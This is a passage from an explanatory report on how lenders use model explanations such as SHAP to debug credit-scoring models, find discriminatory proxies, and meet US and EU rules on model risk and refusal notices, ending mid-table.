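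The original test missed the problem because the held-back loans came from the same faulty table. FinRegLab makes this point about errors that enter the data before developers split it into training and test sets. Testing on more recent loans might not help if the data team counted calls for those loans in the same way. The reliable test uses features that the lender saved when it made each decision.

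The developer can respond in three ways:

- **Remove the feature.** This is quick, but another feature may contain the same leak, such as the number of letters sent to the customer. After retraining, the developer should run the explanations again to see what has taken its place.
- **Correct the feature.** Recounting the calls takes more work but keeps whatever real information they contain. In this case there is hardly any.
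- **Constrain the feature.** Many tree models allow a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature rises. That would not help here, because the leaked feature already moves in a plausible direction.

The developer should expect the retrained model to do worse on the old test data. A better check is to rescore the 200 surprising refusals, then compare the old and new models on later loans with correctly dated features. If the hypothesis was right, the new model should refuse fewer of those customers and rank later borrowers at least as well as the old one does.

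### Missing-value codes and implausible curves

Credit files often use special numbers to mean that a value is missing or doesn't apply. FICO's public dataset on home-equity credit lines, released for a 2018 competition on explainable models, uses −7, −8 and −9 this way. For the number of months since the last late payment, −7 means the condition wasn't met, for example because the borrower has never paid late. A model that treats −7 as an ordinary number will rank the borrowers with the cleanest records next to those who paid late this month.

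The damage a missing-value code such as −7 does depends on the model. A logistic regression with a single weight for the feature will treat −7 as slightly worse than zero months. A tree can learn to separate the negative codes from the real values, so it may predict well despite badly prepared data. But its explanations will still be confusing, and the model may fail if a data supplier changes the code. A partial dependence plot usually shows the problem clearly as a sharp break in the curve at the code. The usual fix is to replace the code with a proper missing value and add a separate yes-or-no feature for the reason it is missing.

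Other faults show up as a curve that changes direction for no obvious reason. Suppose predicted risk falls steadily as income rises, except for a bump just above $50,000. The developer can count the applicants in that range and retrain the model on different samples. If the bump moves or disappears, it is probably noise. If it stays, it may have a real cause, such as a broker who inflates incomes to get past a $50,000 minimum.

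A monotonic constraint would remove the bump in either case. That is reasonable if the bump is noise, but if the broker caused it, the constraint hides a useful warning and leaves the false incomes in the data. Some real effects also change direction. FinRegLab notes that a surprising curve may reflect an error in the data, an error in the model, or a real relationship that nobody knew about.

### Finding the cause of drift

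A feature can be sound when a lender builds the model but become misleading later. Blattner and Spiess distinguish two ways this happens. In a data shift, the mix of applicants changes, for instance because more people with high card balances apply. In a model shift, the meaning of a feature changes. High credit use might signal good access to credit in a strong economy but a shortage of cash in a recession.

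Many banks watch for data shifts with the population stability index. They divide a feature into bands and calculate

PSI = Σ (*qₖ* − *pₖ*) × ln(*qₖ* / *pₖ*)

where *pₖ* is the share of applicants in band *k* when the lender built the model and *qₖ* is the share now. If the share of applicants using more than 80% of their limit rises from 10% to 20%, and there are only two bands, the index is 0.08. The index has a practical drawback for large models, because hundreds of features can trigger alerts that have almost no effect on decisions. FinRegLab reports that banks may therefore give more weight to the features that matter most to the model. Some also track how often each standard refusal reason appears, since a sudden change can point to a change in who is applying.

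Blattner and Spiess tested whether lists of important features help diagnose drift. They trained models on credit-card applicants from 2012 and ran them on a mix of applicants from 2010 and 2015. To judge a list of ten features, they resampled the 2012 applicants until those features had the same distribution as in the 2010 and 2015 mix. They then measured how much of the real change this reproduced. A figure of 100% is a perfect match, and a higher figure means the resampling overshot the real change.

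| How the ten features were chosen | Change in average prediction, simple models | Change in average prediction, complex models | Fall in AUC, simple models | Fall in AUC, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest SHAP values in 2012 | 91% | 147% | 29% | 26% |
| Largest change in distribution | 94% | 302% | 36% | 36% |
| Largest change in importance | 217% | 89% | 97% | 71% |
| At random | 4% | 4% | 4% | 9% |

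The SHAP lists were far better than chance at locating the source of the change in predictions. They accounted for much less of the loss in accuracy, where methods that compared feature importance between the two datasets did better. In a further test that also took account of model shift, no method was clearly best.

These results come from mild conditions, in which the AUC fell by less than two percentage points, and may not carry over to a severe recession. Blattner and Spiess also caution that a close match doesn't prove that the listed features caused the change. The lists are still a good place for a developer to start looking for the cause of drift.

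### Whether people find faults with explanations

In the invented case, the developer drew the right conclusion from the evidence. Experiments suggest that real people often fail to do so, even when the explanation contains the clue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built image classifiers with known faults. In one test, they put every bird in the training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting model classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. All the attribution methods they tried, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, gave weight to the background. The similarity between these attributions and the pattern expected from a background-driven model ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

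They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw images of dogs with the model's predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
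| Model trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The gradient method shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages that over slightly altered copies of the image.)

Most participants noticed that the attributions for the background-driven model didn't highlight what they expected. Even so, some recommended it, and with integrated gradients its median rating was the same as the sound model's. They were much firmer in rejecting the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. The attributions would have been little help in finding the wrong labels. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images in a separate test, the attributions for those images looked much the same as when the labels were correct.

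The participants in that study could see the background. In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where people don't know what to look for. They trained models on hand and knee X-rays and on pictures of dogs, and planted one of three spurious signals in the images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the class associated with that signal.

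This time there were 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible false signals and did not tell the other group. Participants judged dog classifiers from predictions alone or with the help of SmoothGrad, tests for named concepts, or rankings of influential training examples.

None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been warned. Among those who had, only the concept method helped, and only when the signal was visible. In the team's separate measurements, attributions couldn't conclusively distinguish faulty models from sound ones on images without the planted signal. When the signal was present, they sometimes made a sound model appear to rely on it.

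Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who suspects a particular signal to examine inputs that contain it. In the lending example, that means looking at customers with three or more calls, because explanations for people with no calls might look entirely normal.

The choice of explanation method also matters when the fault is known. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a similar false signal and tested how closely different explanations followed the model's behaviour. Smoothed integrated gradients followed it more closely than the plain version, so they were the more promising tool for exposing the fault.

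It isn't clear how far results from images apply to credit. A lending model has named features, and an underwriter may see at once that "number of phone calls" is an odd reason for a refusal. But many credit faults are as hard to see as a slight blur. The faulty call count had the same name as the correct one and a plausible effect, so a developer could easily have accepted it.

A study of professionals working with tabular data gives little reason for more optimism. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) examined how data scientists used SHAP and a type of interpretable model that shows each feature's effect as a curve. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 try to find such problems with the tools, and then surveyed 197. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and they tended to trust the tools too much,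 a problem Jude (2020) also highlights in a summary of the study.

Lenders therefore need checks that don't depend on somebody noticing a strange chart. They can record when each value became available and reject any feature dated after the application. They can also calculate the AUC of each feature on its own and investigate any that look too good. Either check would have caught the phone calls before launch. A lender could also plant a known leak in a practice model to see whether its staff find it.

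### How banks use these checks in validation

According to FinRegLab, validators at many banks use Shapley values, partial dependence plots and ICE plots to judge whether the relationships in a model make sense. They also try to recreate the model from the original data, which can expose undocumented steps in how the data was prepared. The rest of their work mostly tests performance, including how the model performs on later periods and whether small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the score.

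Some lenders also run a swap-set analysis, which compares the people a new model would approve with those the current model approves. Applicants whose result changes are good candidates for local explanations. If the new model refuses many people whom the old one accepted, and the same unfamiliar feature explains most of those refusals, validators can ask the developers about that feature.

A disagreement over the training data can force major rework if it surfaces this late, so many banks let validators comment on important choices during development. Removing or changing a feature after approval can also restart part of the validation. A few banks also validate the explanation tool itself, and Blattner and Spiess's results support this precaution. They tested whether the ten features a tool listed affected predictions more than ten random features or the ten most closely correlated alternatives.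 Two of the 16 SHAP-based lists failed, both on the XGBoost model.

Validation is harder when a bank buys its model. Some vendors provide detailed reports on the features and tests, while others withhold details to protect their intellectual property. The bank remains responsible for complying with the law in either case.

### Current guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, the three main US federal banking regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers traditional statistical models and most machine-learning models, including the gradient-boosted models lenders use for credit scoring. It excludes generative AI, AI agents, and simple fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion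 in assets.

The guidance still calls for challenge by independent experts, validation (generally before first use) and monitoring afterwards. According to the guidance, validators can't always judge a model from its theory, and "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models. It doesn't require any particular explanation method or level of accuracy.

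Regulators cannot enforce the guidance directly and won't criticize banks merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Banks now have more freedom to decide how thoroughly to check a lending model based on their own view of the risk.

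The 2025 paper on explanations from the Bank for International Settlements also proposes that supervisors could accept models with limited explainability if they perform better and banks add suitable safeguards. FinRegLab found that banks generally propose a more complex model only when it predicts better than a simpler one, but that they differ on how large the improvement has to be.

In November 2026, following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework's listed uses include credit decisions, but according to a footnote, it is more relevant to generative or agentic systems, while the April principles apply to other models. The April guidance therefore remains the main reference for a typical credit-scoring model.

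The framework could matter more if banks start to use generative AI or agents in lending. Under it, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and should pay more attention where a failure would have serious consequences. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of a particular use. The framework creates no new requirements, but banks typically follow such guidance closely even when it isn't binding, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

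## Using explanations to find discriminatory features

Correcting a leaked or miscoded feature should make a lending model better. Discriminatory features are harder to deal with, because a feature can predict default accurately and still disadvantage people of a particular race or sex. Feature attributions are fairly good at showing which inputs produce a gap in scores between two groups, but deleting those inputs often does little to close the gap.

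### Direct use, proxies and disparate impact

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The simplest violation is direct use of a protected characteristic, such as race, as an input to the model. This is a form of disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of such a characteristic. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021), whose authors include staff of companies that offer fair-lending tools, disparate treatment is illegal even if nobody at the lender is prejudiced.

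A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, for example, a postcode reveals a lot about an applicant's race. The postcode may predict default for reasons unrelated to race, perhaps because a large local employer is closing, or only because it indicates the applicant's race. A developer can check this by comparing default rates within each group. If Black applicants from certain postcodes default no more often than Black applicants from elsewhere, and the same is true of white applicants, the postcodes add no predictive information beyond race. This check is difficult because US lenders generally can't collect race or ethnicity except for mortgages, so they usually have to estimate it from names and addresses.

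Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group. For example, a lender that ignores income from part-time work would probably refuse more women than men. Disparate impact isn't automatically illegal. Blattner and Spiess describe a three-step legal test. First, the challenger must show that a practice causes disproportionate harm. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. Even if the lender does so, the challenger can win by showing that another practice would reasonably meet the same need with less harm. One such alternative is the ratio of debt to income, which lenders widely use instead of income alone.

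The legal category can depend on why a feature is in the model. Adding a postcode flag to keep out Black applicants is intentional discrimination by proxy, but if software selects the same flag because it predicts default, the result is at most disparate impact. The two models, and therefore their attributions, could be identical.

### Splitting a score gap by feature

For any one applicant, Shapley values add up to the difference between that person's score and the reference score. A developer can average each feature's contribution over everyone in group A, do the same for group B, and subtract. As long as both groups have the same reference, the reference score cancels out:

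average score in A − average score in B = Σ*ⱼ* (average φ*ⱼ* in A − average φ*ⱼ* in B)

Here φ*ⱼ* is the contribution of feature *j*. The formula splits the whole gap between the features, with nothing left over.

Suppose a model predicts the log odds of default by adding up contributions from three features. One is a flag for certain postcodes, which applies to 70% of group A and 20% of group B. When the flag applies, it adds 1.0 to the log odds.

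| Feature | Effect on log odds | Average in A | Average in B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode flag | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | **0.50** |
| Utilization | 0.02 per percentage point | 55% | 45% | 0.20 |
| Late payments | 0.5 each | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Race | Not an input | – | – | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.80** |

The flag accounts for 0.50 of the 0.80 gap, and this result doesn't depend on the reference group. For example, if 45% of the reference group have the flag, each applicant with the flag gets a contribution of 0.55 and each applicant without it gets −0.45. The averages are then 0.25 in group A and −0.25 in group B, which still differ by 0.50. In a model where features interact, the total gap would still be fixed, but its split among the features could change with the reference group.

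Race receives an attribution of zero because the model doesn't use it. That zero is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model has no racial effect. Most of the gap between racial groups comes from a feature that is far more common in one group than the other.

The 0.50 isn't proof of unlawful discrimination either. People with the flag may default more often, and past discrimination may be part of the reason. Blattner and Spiess mention the argument that if lenders charged minority borrowers unfairly high prices, the extra cost would have caused some of them to default. A model trained on these defaults would treat the results of the unfair pricing as ordinary credit risk.

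The split also describes average scores, but lenders make decisions at a cutoff. A feature could add a lot to the average gap by making very risky applicants look even riskier, without changing any decisions. Developers can address this by attributing approvals, instead of scores, to features, as one of the tools in Blattner and Spiess's study did.

### Why deleting the flag may change little

The obvious remedy in the invented example is to delete the postcode flag and retrain the model. This would reduce the gap from 0.80 to 0.30 if nothing else in the data were related to the flag.

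But suppose the lender also records the branch where each person applied. Three branches serve the flagged postcodes, and 95% of applicants with the flag use them, compared with 5% of applicants without it. The original model gave the branches no weight because they added nothing once it had the postcode, but after the postcode is deleted, they become the best available substitute for it.

If the two groups are the same size, about 94% of applicants at the three branches have the flag, compared with about 4% of applicants elsewhere. The retrained model can therefore recover roughly 90% of the flag's effect by adding about 0.9 to the log odds of anyone who applies at those branches. The branches serve 68% of group A and 23% of group B, so they contribute about 0.9 × 0.45, or 0.4, to the gap. Deleting the flag reduces the total gap only from 0.8 to about 0.7.

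The developer could also delete the branches, but a real credit file may contain dozens of weaker substitutes. Together they could provide much of the same information, even though none would look suspicious alone. Each deletion also removes some information unrelated to race, so the model may become less accurate while the gap hardly changes.

### Testing the tools on real credit data

In the FinRegLab–Stanford study, updated in July 2023, Blattner and Spiess tested whether explanation tools could find the features behind a gap, and then whether knowing those features helped to build a fairer model.

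They used two models with relatively few features, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and two with hundreds of features, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network. The credit bureau data didn't include race, so they estimated whether each applicant belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. About a fifth of applicants did. In the test data, 22% of minority applicants defaulted, compared with 13% of the others.

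The main measure was the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate for minority applicants divided by the approval rate for everyone else. Lenders often use 0.8 as a minimum, and some use 0.9 internally. When each model's cutoff was set for a predicted default rate of 5% among approved applicants, the ratio was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.68 for the small neural network, 0.73 for XGBoost and 0.81 for the larger neural network. The complex models were also more accurate. This is encouraging for lenders that want to move away from scorecards, but none of the models had gone through the repeated fairness testing that lenders carry out before using a model.

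Six companies and the research team then used 11 methods to list the ten features most responsible for the gap. Eight methods combined a feature's importance to the model with its relationship to minority status. Two others altered or removed the data for one feature at a time and measured the gap again, and the last selected the features that best predicted minority status.

To check a list, the researchers resampled the applicants so that a listed feature had the same distribution in both groups. After resampling on the number of bankruptcies, for example, minority applicants no longer had more of them. Balancing a well-chosen feature this way should raise the adverse impact ratio more than balancing a random one. The results below are for a cutoff of 10% predicted default.

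| Average rise in the ratio | One listed feature | One random feature | Three listed features | Three random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| XGBoost | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Larger neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The lists were most informative for the complex models, where one listed feature raised the ratio about three times as much as a random one. For single features, the SHAP-based methods beat random choice 98% of the time, the methods based on LIME or a similar tool 88%, and the three methods that ignored importance only 19%. That is a poor result for removing one feature at a time, which many lenders have long done with logistic regression.

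Resampling on one feature also changes the features correlated with it. For example, a sample with fewer bankruptcies will also have fewer missed payments. The researchers therefore ran a second test, changing only the ten listed features in each file. They measured the gap in average predicted risk, divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. For the logistic regression, this gap shrank from 0.57 to 0.05. For XGBoost, it only shrank from 0.57 to 0.51, and the adverse impact ratio got worse, falling from 0.63 to 0.51. One likely reason is that in an unconstrained model the same change can help some minority applicants and hurt others.

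The best methods agreed on nearly eight of the ten features for the simple models and nearly six for the complex ones. Agreement rose when the researchers grouped related features. So a lender can be reasonably confident in a finding such as "late payments on credit cards account for much of this gap", but less confident about which exact feature ranks first.

### Searching for less discriminatory models

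The second half of the study covered less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that serve the lender's purpose about as well as the original but with a smaller disparity. Five companies recommended changes, and the research team added an open-source method.

For the four shared models, two of the companies' responses were to drop the features most responsible for the gap. On XGBoost, the better one reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate. In the worst results, models lost accuracy without becoming any fairer. Dropping features sometimes appeared to work on the simple models, but for those models the researchers had let software choose replacements for the missing features, so the improvement wasn't due to deletion alone. Another company proposed weighting the training records differently, which changed almost nothing.

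Three automated searches did better. The research team's method trained models to minimise a combination of prediction error and the gap between groups, varying the weight on the gap to produce a range of models. A second method added adversarial debiasing, in which another model is trained to predict minority status from the lending model's predictions, and the lending model is trained to make that difficult. The third tried many combinations of features and training settings without using minority status, so that a separate team could compare the finished models for fairness.

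The next table shows the fairest XGBoost alternative from each search, with a cutoff of 20% predicted default. The approval rates are approximate.

| Model | Minority applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Rise in false approval rate for minority applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 56% | 78% | 0.72 | – |
| First alternative | 66% | 80% | 0.83 | 7 points |
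| Second alternative | 67% | 78% | 0.86 | 8 points |
| Third alternative | 76% | 86% | 0.88 | 16 points |

The last column counts approvals of people who later defaulted. A default harms the borrower as well as the lender, so these gains come with real harm. In general, raising the ratio by about 10 percentage points reduced the AUC by about 2.5 points. Blattner and Spiess point out that fair-lending law gives lenders little explicit guidance on which trade-off to choose.

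The improvements held up when the researchers tested the models on a different set of applicants, 28% of whom belonged to a minority. When the companies searched again on this population without knowing who belonged to a minority, they lost another one or two points of AUC for the same gain in fairness. Being able to search without this information is useful because lenders may not be allowed to train a model with data on race, even to make it fairer. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* says such training methods are unlikely to be acceptable under ECOA, and that searches over features and settings are likely to raise less concern.

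### Whether inspecting inputs can establish fairness

The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that fair-lending law relies too heavily on examining a model's inputs. A model can still use information about race when race is left out, because software can reconstruct much of that information from other data. Banning proxies doesn't solve the problem either, because many features in a large dataset are slightly correlated with race, and the useful information may lie in combinations of them. Gillis therefore wants regulators to run a lender's model on a set population of borrowers and compare the outcomes for different groups.

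Gillis's earlier paper with Spiess, *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), gives another reason to distrust lists of inputs. They fitted the same kind of model to different random samples of mortgage data. The resulting models used quite different features, but their predictions for each racial group were similar. A regulator who approved one of these models and rejected another because of their features would have been reacting mostly to chance.

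The usual reply is that an outcome test can reveal a gap but doesn't show the lender what to investigate. Blattner and Spiess suggest using lists of influential features to decide which inputs need a documented business reason, and to catch any that are nearly stand-ins for race. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* recommends using attributions to guide the search itself. Developers can first try removing features that add a lot to the disparity but little to accuracy, and adding predictive features that contribute less to the disparity. This is more careful than deleting the top-ranked features, which failed in the experiments.

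Gillis is right that establishing fairness requires comparing a model's scores across groups. In the invented example, race had an attribution of zero before and after the deletion, and only the two groups' scores showed that the deletion had changed little. Attributions are still a sensible way to choose what to examine next.

Later research has concentrated on searching for less discriminatory models. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that most prediction problems have many equally accurate models with different disparities, so companies should have a duty to look for the less discriminatory ones. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun developed a search method for linear models in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). It either finds a fairer model that meets the lender's performance requirements or proves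 that no such linear model exists. This proof would help a lender defend its model, since an ordinary search can fail just because it wasn't thorough enough.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas caution in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that a model can look fairer on the data used to find it but not on new applicants. They conclude that the law can't define a less discriminatory alternative by numbers alone and also needs a standard for what counts as a reasonable search.

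### What changed in US law in 2026

US lenders had a strong legal reason to look for alternatives because Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had recognised disparate impact since 1977. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed this "effects test", and it took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, says this is the first time the CFPB has taken that position. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

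Disparate treatment is still illegal. Under the new official commentary, it includes the use of neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics, but only if the lender designed or applied them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. This makes attributions less useful as legal evidence, because they can show that a postcode flag produces most of a gap but not why the lender included it.

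WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* explains that the CFPB mainly argues that ECOA, unlike some other anti-discrimination laws, has no language providing for liability based on effects. The agency also points out that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine suggests in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* that the rule could lower banks' risk of compliance problems and lawsuits.

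Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, sets out the critics' case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. NCLC argues that Congress modelled this ban on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate-impact claims. Congress later amended ECOA several times without rejecting the regulators' reading of it. NCLC also considers strong protection especially important now that opaque models approve and price credit.

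The dispute is unlikely to end with the CFPB's interpretation, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree with this one. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, but didn't ask the court in its lawsuit to suspend the rule in the meantime.

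How much the change matters to a lender depends on what it sells and where:

- **Mortgages and other home loans.** The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. It covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured on one, including home-equity credit lines. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on disparate impact, but NCLC maintains that the claims would remain available.
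- **Credit cards, car loans and personal loans.** Here borrowers may have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland wrote protections against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026.

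A national lender therefore still has good reason to measure disparities and look for alternatives, but a lender that makes only car loans in a state with weaker laws has much less reason to do so.

Federal concern about proxies also persists. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies and lead to unfair lending. Renting is more common in some racial groups than others, and a gap in employment may reflect time spent raising children, which is more common among women.

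But rent records can also help people who have always paid rent on time and never had a credit card. A lender that deleted all rent data could refuse some of the people it wanted to protect. It would do better to compare approval and default rates in each group with and without the data, and to check whether rent history still predicts repayment among applicants of the same race.

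## What the law requires lenders to tell refused applicants

Lenders can keep their internal explanations of a decision private, so a refused applicant may get only what the law requires them to disclose. In the United States, this is mainly a short list of reasons, which the lender must be ready to give but doesn't have to explain. In the European Union, applicants usually have to ask for details, but they can get an account of how the lender assessed them and ask for a person to review the decision.

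### Reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Congress amended ECOA in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. The duty applies when a lender refuses an application, closes an account, declines to raise a credit limit or worsens the terms of a particular customer's account. It doesn't apply if the applicant accepts a counteroffer, so someone who asks for $10,000 and accepts $4,000 has no right under ECOA to know why the lender offered less.

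The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice can either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An applicant who isn't given the reasons has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Regulation B includes sample forms for both options, as CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* shows.

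The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. The official commentary, published as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
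- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The last rule makes notices much less informative than the attributions behind them. The invented applicant from earlier sections was using 90% of a credit limit and had three late payments. The lender could list only "credit utilization" and "late payments" as its reasons. It wouldn't have to disclose the score, the cutoff, how much each factor contributed or the extra risk point for having both problems at once.

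The second and third rules can also conflict. A refusal by a model with 300 inputs may depend on a dozen features of similar weight, and the commentary doesn't specify how large a contribution has to be to count as principal. It also doesn't require any one method of selecting reasons.

The reasons must also come from the right part of the lender's process:

| What led to the refusal | What the notice must list |
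|---|---|
| An automatic rule, such as one against recent bankruptcy | The factor that triggered the rule |
| The score | Factors in the scoring model |
| An underwriter's judgement, after the applicant passed the scoring stage | Factors the underwriter considered |
| An underwriter's judgement, after a borderline score | Factors from both stages |

SHAP values alone therefore can't supply the reasons for every refusal.

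Regulation B requires accuracy but doesn't define a test for it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the text and the purposes of US notice law call for faithful explanations. But they show that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A lender that wants to prove its reasons are accurate first has to choose a measure and defend it.

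### Scores and sources under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

While ECOA covers the reasons for a decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) mainly covers the information behind it. If a refusal rests even partly on a credit bureau's report, the lender must name the bureau, give its contact details, and explain that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. The applicant can get a free copy of the report by asking within 60 days, and can dispute anything in it that is wrong or incomplete. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate.

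If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. FCRA requires these factors to appear in order of importance, but the commentary on Regulation B sets no such order for the principal reasons.

The list of key factors and the list of principal reasons can't replace each other, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a lender's model combines a bureau score of 690 with the applicant's income, rent and time in the job, and refuses the application mainly because the rent is too high for the income. The key factors might be a short credit history and two recent inquiries. These would explain why the score wasn't higher, but they had little to do with the refusal. The commentary states that listing key factors doesn't satisfy ECOA. Telling applicants that the lender used a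 credit report doesn't satisfy it either. If the lender refused the application because the report showed unpaid debts, it has to list the unpaid debts.

An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained the information, as PYMNTS explains for rent records. If the record came from a credit bureau, the applicant can see the file and dispute it with the bureau. If the lender got the information directly from the landlord, the applicant has a narrower right under the FCRA to ask in writing, within 60 days, what kind of information the lender relied on.

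Neither law requires the lender to reopen a refused application after a bureau corrects a mistake in the applicant's record, so the applicant may have to apply again.

### Three purposes of a notice

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces three main purposes of these notices to a 1976 Senate report and two appeals court rulings.

The first is to deter discrimination. A lender that must explain a refusal has more reason not to base it on improper grounds. This works only if the stated reasons are true and reasonably precise. In the postcode example from the previous section, an honest notice would list the applicant's address as a reason, and the applicant or a regulator could then ask why it mattered. They could not do so if the notice gave only a vague reason such as "insufficient credit profile".

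Another purpose is to correct errors. The Senate report mentions lenders that act on "misinformation or inadequate information". The FCRA part of the notice tells applicants where to dispute a mistake.

The third purpose is to teach applicants what to improve before they apply again. Lenders needn't say how or why a factor counted, and that rule works against this purpose most directly. "Length of residence" at least suggests that staying at the same address would help, but "number of accounts" could mean too many or too few.

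A lender's stated reason could serve one purpose well and another badly. For example, "age of automobile" helps expose a strange model and catch a wrong entry on the form, but it is poor advice for someone who can't afford a newer car.

### What the CFPB said about complex algorithms

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published two circulars on how the notice rules apply to machine-learning models.

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB addressed models so complex that the lender can't tell why an applicant was refused. It said that ECOA doesn't permit a lender to use such a model if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB said it expected lenders to be able to validate post hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and warned that this might be impossible for some of the less interpretable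 models.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered how lenders word their reasons. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB was concerned that lenders would tick the nearest one even when it didn't fit. In one of the circular's examples, a model refuses someone because of their profession. Ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender thought of profession as a guide to future income. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

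The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and does not appear to have replaced them. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists them individually. The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general reasons for the whole batch. The CFPB wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for companies to have relied on non-binding guidance. The notice doesn't say that the circulars misread ECOA. It describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the CFPB won't enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

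The practical effect is smaller than it may seem, because much of what the circulars said came from rules that remain in place:

| Statement | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
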